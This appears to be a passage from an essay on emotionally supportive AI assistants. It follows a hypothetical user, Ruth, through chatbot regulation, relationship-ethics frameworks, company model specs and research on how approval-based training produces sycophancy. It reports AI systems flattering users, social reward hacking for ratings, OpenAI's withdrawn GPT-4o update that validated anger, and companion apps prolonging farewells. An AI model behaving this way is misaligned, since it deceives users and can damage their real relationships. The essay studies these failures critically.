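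The proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave more decisions to users, who could disable features such as endless scrolling (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, The Brussels Times, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the proposal's bans on manipulative design but objects that it still expects users to do too much of the work. The option to disable a feature helps only people who find it and want to use it. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

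Neither California's nor New York's chatbot law stops a chatbot from flattering an adult. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which may include a general assistant with a memory. For users the operator knows are minors, it requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York's definition, given in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), is narrower. The law covers only companions that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research, so it might well not cover Ruth's assistant.

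California has since gone further for children. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could guarantee that the chatbots wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The law he signed in September 2026, which OpenAI supported, allows access with limits. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets defaults that only a parent can change: no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from simulating romance with children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on chatbots for emotional support.

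This law could affect adults too. Operators must either determine users' ages, normally from information supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the child protections. If an operator chose the second option, an adult would have an assistant with no memory and a two-hour daily limit until the operator knew they weren't a child. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. If that change takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws, it would leave a six-month gap before most of the new protections begin.

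China's Measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the Measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer such interaction, so an assistant that comforted someone every night could be covered. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. For users of any age, providers may not please people so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships, and may not design a service to replace social contact. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also shut a service down. The Measures don't prohibit comfort as such, and City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) includes an article that encourages the use of these services as company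 for older people.

If Ruth lived in China, she couldn't waive the ban on excessive pleasing, even if she understood the risk and preferred an assistant that always took her side. Followers of Mill and Feinberg would call that hard paternalism. They should find other parts of the Measures easier to accept, because those rules restrict companies and help adults act on decisions they have already made. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out the "one more thing" reply from the farewell experiment. Providers must also let users copy or delete their chat history.

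## The case for judging the relationship as a whole

China's ban on excessive pleasing applies only when the pleasing makes people dependent and damages their real relationships. To enforce it, officials would need to know something about a user's life as well as what the software wrote. Some researchers would judge all comfort design this way. They think warmth, memory and constant availability are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that designers should ask whether the relationship serves the user over time.

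An offer to draft a message might help Ruth get unstuck on the second night of the quarrel, but on the sixtieth the same offer might help her put off sending anything. Alberts argues that we should look at how a system treats someone over an ongoing relationship, even when its wording and its makers' intentions seem harmless. People can tire of a message they liked at first if they keep getting it.

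This view can also explain why each of the other views seems right about some of Ruth's evenings, because she may need relief in the first week and a push in the tenth.

### What makes a relationship with an assistant appropriate

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, set out a framework for these relationships. Five of the six researchers, including Alberts, worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so they were writing about a kind of product their employer sells. The paper deliberately uses "appropriate" to mean only "not inappropriate", so the framework sets a minimum and leaves people to decide what sort of relationship, if any, they want with an AI. It covers general assistants as well as companion apps, because people can also become attached to a tutor or a work assistant.

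Manzini and colleagues think four features set these relationships apart from the ones people have with a calculator or a search engine:

- **Human-like cues over a long time.** The assistant speaks fluently and stores earlier conversations, so users feel that they are dealing with the same someone each time.
- **Agency.** It can carry out a plan without asking about every step, so users may hand over decisions they meant to keep.
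- **Generality.** A child who opens a tutoring program to learn coding may end up confiding in it. A tutor and a confidant have different obligations, and it becomes unclear which ones apply.
- **Depth of dependence.** Someone who uses one assistant for many essential tasks is in trouble if it fails.

Generality is probably the most important of these for Ruth. She could equally use the same assistant for work emails, but it has become something like a counsellor without anybody deciding that it should. The company is also a third party to the relationship and can change the assistant whenever it likes.

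The framework takes four values from the ethics of human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. There is a case against a relationship if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, though it needn't do someone good every day. Flourishing concerns whether people can grow, over the longer term, into who they want to be. Autonomy requires consent from someone who is able to give it, understands what they are agreeing to and isn't under pressure. Care is a commitment to meet another person's needs, and is especially important when one side has much more power.

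| Value | How Ruth's assistant could fail her | What Manzini and colleagues recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | It gives bad advice, or a disturbing reply to something she had told nobody else | Test for both before release, and study the effects of long use |
| Flourishing | It always agrees, so she never reconsiders her own part in the quarrel | Investigate how far to personalise, whether to monitor time spent, and whether to serve immediate wants or longer-term interests |
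| Autonomy | She becomes so attached that the company can steer her | Never design for emotional dependence, test for it anyway, and find ways to seek consent again as use continues |
| Care | The company withdraws it after she has come to need it | Reduce the harm when a service ends, learn from users what they need, and bring in experts or stay out of the area |

The duties of care go furthest beyond what people normally expect of a seller. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a programme for getting around the city because an AI assistant already helps with that. If the company drops that function, it may have broken no promise, but it has left the person worse off than if the assistant had never existed. By this standard, OpenAI handled GPT-4o's final retirement, which it announced in advance, better than the model's sudden withdrawal the previous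 August.

The framework doesn't require anyone to use an assistant for self-improvement. Manzini and colleagues point out that this would be too much to demand even of human friendships. They want developers to support personal growth for users who want it, and people who defend adult choice could accept that.

They also admit that the comparison with human relationships has limits. If an assistant has no experiences, it can't flourish or feel concern for anyone, and some people may want an AI precisely because it isn't like a person. The four values come from Western philosophy and may not suit every culture. The framework also focuses on the user, but a relationship that is good for the user can be bad for other people. Assessing only how Ruth is getting on would leave out her friend, who is still out of pocket for the deposit.

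### Socioaffective alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act in line with people's goals and values. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this is harder in a long relationship because the assistant helps shape what the user wants. Socioaffective alignment is about how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and the user create together, where each keeps influencing the other. Gabriel also worked on the framework for appropriate relationships.

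Kirk and colleagues describe a danger they call social reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in training by doing something the designers didn't want. In social reward hacking, a system uses emotional and social cues to get better ratings, longer conversations or more disclosure, in ways that harm the user's longer-term well-being. For example, an assistant might learn to take Ruth's side because people rate agreement highly, even if agreeing with her harms her.

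A user's present and future interests can conflict. At one in the morning Ruth wants to hear that she was right, but next spring she may wish that something had made her think about the deposit. Companies can easily record what users click on and how they rate a reply. It is much harder to find out what users would want if they were fully informed and had time to think, so a system trained on clicks and ratings will tend to favour the present. But Ruth's later wishes aren't always right either, and if designers gave them priority every night, she might never get any comfort.

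Autonomy and influence are also in tension. People change each other in any close relationship, and an assistant that had no effect on Ruth's thinking would be no use to her. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of influence leave her in charge of her own choices. Steering her towards ringing her friend is influence too, and tricking her into it would be unacceptable even if the outcome were good. Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing shared decision-making from medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes goals and values. The assistant could point out that it has heard only one side and offer to go through the other, leaving Ruth to decide whether to accept and whether to ring.

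Kirk and colleagues add a third tension, between the company people get from AI and their need for other people. They relate all three to basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others. An assistant can make someone feel that one of these needs is met while making it harder to actually meet. For example, Ruth may feel less alone after a long chat but have lost a friend by the summer.

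### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

AI companies have adopted much of this language. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from OpenAI, describes models' effect on people's emotional well-being as the most pressing thing the company can influence for now. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each published a long document about how their models should behave.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to get better at programming. When people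 rely on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel a compulsion. They are just as worried about paternalism. They don't want Claude to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, or to be condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions. They also warn against a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. Training Claude to follow this rule even when it does the person no good might produce a model that is more concerned with protecting itself than with helping.

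In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, organising the guidance around five values that include human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care means considering the situation of anyone the model's work affects, following the relevant social and professional norms, and being dependable. Care in this sense is closer to a conscientious professional's than to a friend's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI removed material on kindness and loving humanity, which the company had treated as guidance about style.

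In passages Mowshowitz quotes on the tension between present and future interests, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, to consequences they had overlooked or to a chance to think. For instance, it can mention that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what users will decide as a decision they have already made.

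Both documents seem to allow the assistant to discourage its own use, for example by writing to Ruth, "We've gone over this on 26 nights. Is it still helping?" Anthropic's covers the case more directly, because it discusses reliance on Claude and lets Claude respond when it can reasonably infer that the reliance is bad for the person. The OpenAI passages are about users' decisions in general, so someone has to apply them to the decision to keep using the model. Neither those passages nor what Askell and Carlsmith write about reliance includes an instruction to ration conversations or turn Ruth away.

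The documents could lead to different behaviour if Ruth answered that it was helping and told the assistant to stop asking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of OpenAI's rules, with firm limits only where people need protecting. Newsroom America describes support for human agency as one of the new defaults, so Ruth could probably switch the question off. That respects her choice, but it is more worrying if a developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's model can switch it off for her.

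Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. Claude has to respect Ruth's right to make decisions about her own life and also give weight to her long-term flourishing. Anthropic's text allows Claude to drop the subject for good, or to drop it for now and raise it again a month later. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Companies, friends and professionals

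The comparison with a trusted friend leaves out the company's commercial interest. A friend who has heard about the cancelled holiday ten times would be delighted if Ruth sorted it out, and a doctor with a full waiting room gains nothing from an unnecessary appointment. A company may lose a subscriber when Ruth no longer needs to talk at night. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. Both statements are welcome, but OpenAI's intention will be hardest to keep when sales are falling.

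Ruth also has less influence over an assistant than over a friend. Manzini and colleagues point out that ordinary sanctions such as disappointment, anger or loss of respect don't work on software that has no feelings. The company can suffer if enough people complain, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, but one unhappy customer costs it very little.

One reply is that professionals have conflicts of interest too. A therapist in private practice loses income when a client recovers. Clients don't rely entirely on the therapist's good nature, because professions have codes of conduct and bodies that hear complaints, some of which can stop a person from practising. So perhaps companies whose products do similar work should have similar duties. Manzini and colleagues suggest that the norms for therapists, which combine friendliness with some emotional distance, could be a template for assistants.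 They also describe proposals based on fiduciary duties, which require someone in a position of trust to act in the interests of the person who depends on them. They don't think these duties carry over unchanged, but argue that the reasons for them plausibly apply once people depend on assistants for essential needs.

A good therapist would agree with Ruth on what she wanted from their sessions, check from time to time whether they were helping, and prepare her for the end of them. An assistant with a memory could do all of this, but its maker would have little commercial reason to want it to prepare her to stop using it.

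The professional model also has problems. Ruth never hired a therapist, and she would find the assistant insufferable if it reviewed her goals every time she asked for a recipe. The duties could begin only after someone had used it for emotional support for weeks, but then the company would have to monitor private conversations to know when they began. Legal liability might also lead to the defensive behaviour that Askell and Carlsmith want to avoid, where an assistant recommends a therapist whenever anyone sounds sad, mainly to protect its maker.

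Enforcement is a bigger problem. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own standards, train their models to meet them, and do most of the checking. Ruth can't take her complaint to a professional body that could stop the assistant from practising. Talk of care might even make her position worse. Manzini and colleagues observe that friendly, personalised software can lead people to expect loyalty from it and from the company behind it. If the company hasn't accepted a duty of loyalty, she is trusting it more than she should. The case for professional duties is therefore convincing only if someone outside the company can enforce them.

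### Can anyone audit the standard?

An outside auditor would have to decide what counts as serving the user over time. In a difficult case like Ruth's, one auditor might read her chats and see a woman gradually letting go of a bad friendship, while another might see someone avoiding a phone call. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement sacrifices some predictability and transparency. They mostly prefer judgement anyway, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

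A vague standard can also help a company excuse bad behaviour. If only the relationship as a whole counts, the maker of a companion app could defend the "one more thing" goodbye by pointing to all the comfort the app provides. The framework of Manzini and colleagues is less open to this defence because its values are minimum requirements, so a good score on one doesn't make up for failing another. They say developers shouldn't design an assistant to make users believe it missed them, and they make no exception for users whose lives are going well. The claim that no single feature is good or bad is therefore too strong. Some features can be ruled out in advance, and the rest can be judged by the relationship as a whole.

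Defenders can also reply that courts already work with vague standards. To decide whether a doctor took reasonable care, judges hear evidence from other doctors and look at earlier cases. The standard becomes more precise as cases accumulate. Nobody has built much of a record like this for AI assistants yet, which is a reason to start building one.

Some of the duties are easy enough to check now without judging Ruth's life. An auditor could find out whether the assistant claims to have missed people, whether the company tested for emotional dependence and what it found, how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model, and whether it rewards staff for increasing the time people spend with the assistant.

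To go further, auditors could invent two users and have each talk to the assistant on 30 simulated nights. They would need to keep the assistant's memory switched on so that it could draw on earlier conversations. Both users would start with Ruth's quarrel. One would gradually report seeing other people and feeling better, while the other would report cancelling plans to stay in and chat. If the assistant treated them the same way on the last night, it would not be responding to how the relationship was going. The test would show whether the company's promises had any effect on its product, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant did real people any good, since the users are invented.

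## Can an AI system be warm and still tell the truth?

An auditor reading Ruth's chats might first check whether the assistant can comfort her and also mention that her friend is still out of pocket for the deposit. If it can do both, much of the conflict between the five views becomes an engineering problem. People who want easier interaction could have it without false reassurance. People who value friction would keep the corrective feedback, adults would get the information they need to make their own choices, and companies couldn't excuse flattery as necessary for friendliness. Some disagreements would remain. Zohar and colleagues think relief can be harmful in itself, and a company might be able to build an honest, warm assistant and still prefer to sell a flattering one. If the assistant can't do both, people who hold any of the five views have to say how much accuracy they would give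 up for comfort.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a program that predicts text into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

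Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how liking can turn into agreement. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it works roughly like this:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Some pick the reply that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If agreeing replies win more often than corrections, they earn higher rewards.
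3. Training shifts the assistant towards replies with high rewards. In the idealised case, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes.

This can magnify a small bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model agrees with a certain false belief 40% of the time and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model now agrees 50% of the time. With β at 3, it agrees 69% of the time, more often than the raters preferred agreement. A model that almost never agreed before training would barely change, because there would be little to amplify.

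Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a model agrees with the user, by just enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. This should be easier to do for questions about arithmetic than for questions about quarrels, because trainers need to know when the user is wrong.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

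The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not require new models to pass a sycophancy test before release. It trusted the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

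In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems in a model as a reason to block a launch.

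This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. But the episode shows that asking users whether they like a model can fail to detect sycophancy, and may even make it look like an improvement.

### Other sources of agreement

Training models on people's preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, copies trained only on example replies scored at least 92% as high as copies that had also gone through preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the data that developers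 choose for the earlier stages.

This doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause in OpenAI's case, because the open models learned from ready-made sets of comparisons rather than new thumbs-up ratings. Developers also use existing models to write example replies for training new ones, so a model trained on ratings could pass on a habit of agreeing.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets of people's preferences between replies. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The third showed almost no difference. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right.

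The datasets differed sharply when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote for the reply they prefer, the margin in favour of agreement was 23 points. In Community Alignment, whose creators recruited people in five countries to study differing values, the margin was slightly negative. Ruth's account of the quarrel may well contain such claims, so it matters whose preferences a company collects.

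Memory can add to the problem after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta put a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. Ruth's assistant has weeks of notes about her, which may have a similar effect.

### Five models retrained to sound warm

Training on approval rewards both tone and content, so it can't show whether a warm tone alone makes a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone. They told GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then retrained five models on the new replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

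The original and warm versions answered the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also tried adding the user's feelings, a false belief or both to the questions. In one example, a user says they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat.

The paper's abstract reports that error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models. Most of the averages in its results are lower:

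| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These average increases exceeded 10 points only when the user was sad or had stated a false belief. Even the smaller increases matter, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. When asked whether coughing prevents heart attacks, one warm model called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026).

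The result for sadness is the most worrying, since people looking for warmth are often sad. But the questions had clear answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people may rarely share something personal and ask a factual question together in this way.

### What the cold comparison rules out

Retraining can damage a model regardless of what it is trained to do, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to show that warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length.

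In their best check, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style and retrained the three largest models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So for these three models, the warm versions' extra errors can't have come simply from retraining, these particular conversations or a change of style in any direction.

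The cold comparison doesn't prove that friendliness itself caused the errors. GPT-4o may have softened corrections or dropped details when it rewrote the replies to be warmer, and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. They also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. When they retrained GPT-4o, they used a lower learning rate for the cold version, so each training step changed it less. Instructing models to be warm without retraining them had weaker and less consistent effects, though accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

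In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a comparison that the earlier study lacked. They retrained three models of about 8 billion parameters on ordinary ChatGPT replies, leaving the tone of the replies unchanged. These models often got worse too. Llama, for example, lost 9 points on a test of common falsehoods, the same drop as in the version trained on warm rewrites. The researchers conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

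Both findings could be right. The critics used nearly ten times as many conversations, but they used only small models, which retraining may damage more easily. The cold comparison used much larger models.

Their next experiment is less favourable to warmth than the paper's title suggests. They trained models on two sets of replies to the same 4,803 prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other was adaptive, with a tone that was direct for mathematics, firm for resisting flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 9 to 23 points below the original models, and always below the adaptive ones. On common falsehoods and medical knowledge, the warm models did as well as the adaptive ones or better.

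Adaptive training also reduced sycophancy, but only slightly. The most improved model went from resisting the user's opinion about 4% of the time to about 10%. The researchers chose the tone for each question based on its source, so the method may not suit Ruth, whose messages mix feelings with claims about what happened. In a small trial on one model, rewarding empathy directly made replies more empathetic but weakened honesty and factual recall.

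### When the assistant takes the user's side

Ruth's assistant could get every fact right and still falsely assure her that she did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of agreement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 models they tested, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

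The models responded to three kinds of message. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. The headline figure seems to be the average of these three numbers, so it is better read as a gap of about 49 percentage points than as about 50% more endorsements.

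For the advice requests and harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants got replies that either approved or disapproved of what they had done in a conflict. They rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the approving replies changed these ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

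| Experiment | What participants did | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a (804 people) | Imagined a conflict and read a reply in a warm or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| 2b (801 people) | Imagined a conflict and read a reply that they thought came from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| 3 (800 people) | Discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

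When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received the AI's approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% better, trusted the AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that optimised for any of these reactions would encourage the AI to give the approval that made people less willing to apologise. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably already had firmer views, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person.

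In Experiment 2a, a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The harm came from approval, whatever its tone. According to Stanford's (2026) account of the study, models rarely told users outright that they were right and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When someone said they had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model said this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Making Ruth's assistant colder wouldn't protect her from replies like that.

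### Objections to the study

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show approval changing people's behaviour, but questions the comparison with humans. Meng's main objection, quoted in the Simanaitis Says blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warns that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

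Cheng and colleagues agree in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often treat AI as objective, and they found similar results with paid online raters. They say it is still unclear whether a comparison with close friends would show a larger or smaller gap. Their reply seems fair. Ruth's sister might take her side too, but Ruth would know why. In experiment 2b, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

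A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this design can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

In one experiment, 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, a more sycophantic one or none at all before deciding. The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, after chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic AI weakened this effect but didn't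 push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats helped because even one-sided replies contained useful information and experienced users may allow for the bias. The result is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always leave people worse off. It may not apply to Ruth, though, because few people spend weeks feeling aggrieved about a stock-market forecast.

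The two studies also seem to disagree about what users want, possibly because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared mild with heavy flattery, and found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng's participants compared approval with criticism, so people may like support and still get tired of flattery.

### Newer models and attempts to separate the two

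Some newer models rarely give in on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of zero in 22 of 24 comparisons using GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when it tested models on the same dispute told from each side, they cleared both parties in 60% to 80% of cases, even with a prompting method meant to improve their moral reasoning. The samples were small, but they suggest that if Ruth and her friend each asked an assistant who was to blame, it might tell both of them that they weren't.

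Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy, which suggests that the market isn't simply making models more flattering. An audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), found low sycophancy on average, but the more sycophantic replies tended to score worse for truthfulness. One automated judge gave both scores, so part of that link may come from the judge.

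In August 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI tried to make it warmer without flattery by adding small touches such as "Good question". Dataconomy's *GPT 5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) quotes the company as saying internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the attempt worked.

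Independent researchers also have trouble measuring sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening and the same reasoning but reached different conclusions. A widely used scoring method flagged both replies in a pair as sycophantic. It also flagged a reply that said "telling someone they're a shoo-in without a written offer created real harm", even though that isn't flattery. A study that relies on such a scorer could find a link between warmth and sycophancy partly because the scorer counts warmth as sycophancy.

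Researchers have also tried to separate the two by adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports turning sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise up or down independently in three models. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), however, steering a model away from sycophancy also cut its agreement with correct statements of established fact, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Using the second method would make an assistant contrarian without making it more honest.

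### Is the trade-off inherent?

A reply can be both warm and truthful. "That sounds painful, and I think you owe her the deposit" is kind and direct. The evidence suggests that the trade-off between warmth and truth comes from particular kinds of training, though it seems to be the default. People often show kindness by avoiding disagreement, so a model that learns warmth from human conversation may also learn to avoid disagreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to be more sycophantic when they adopt more agreeable personas, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

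Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The adaptive training by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues is a step toward combining the two, but it mostly assigns warmth and firmness to different topics. None of these studies has shown that a model can stay fully warm and accurate with a sad user who is wrong.

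A decisive experiment would start with one capable, current model and train four versions of it on the same conversations:

- One would learn from the original replies.
- One would learn from cold replies that correct the user's mistakes.
- One would learn from warm replies that avoid contradicting the user.
- One would learn from warm replies that correct the user's mistakes.

Researchers would match the replies for length and detail, use the same training settings and repeat each run several times. They would then test all four versions on factual questions from sad users with false beliefs, and on quarrels told from both sides. People who didn't know which version they were reading would rate its warmth, because an automated scorer might label kindness as flattery.

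If the warm, corrective version made no more errors than the cold one and seemed as warm as the accommodating one, the trade-off between warmth and accuracy would come from training. If it still made more errors than the cold one however carefully researchers wrote the examples, the conflict would be deeper, at least for that kind of model.

An AI system might also be just as accurate but seem colder. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links sycophancy with empathy in people's perceptions of AI, so some users may see agreement as part of being kind. Better training data wouldn't solve this, because those users would find any assistant less warm if it told them they were wrong.

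## Does comfort in the moment leave people better off later?

Ruth's assistant could be kind and accurate and still do her no good in the long run. It might tell her gently every night that she owed her friend the deposit, and she might go to bed calmer and better informed. But by spring she might have spent so many evenings with it that she had lost touch with two more friends. Chatbots can lower people's stress for a few weeks, but we can't infer from that how their lives go afterwards.

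Research on this question has mostly measured loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. Many researchers use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that asks how often people feel left out or lack companionship. People can become less lonely without becoming happier, so some studies also measure mood or general well-being.

### What each kind of study can show

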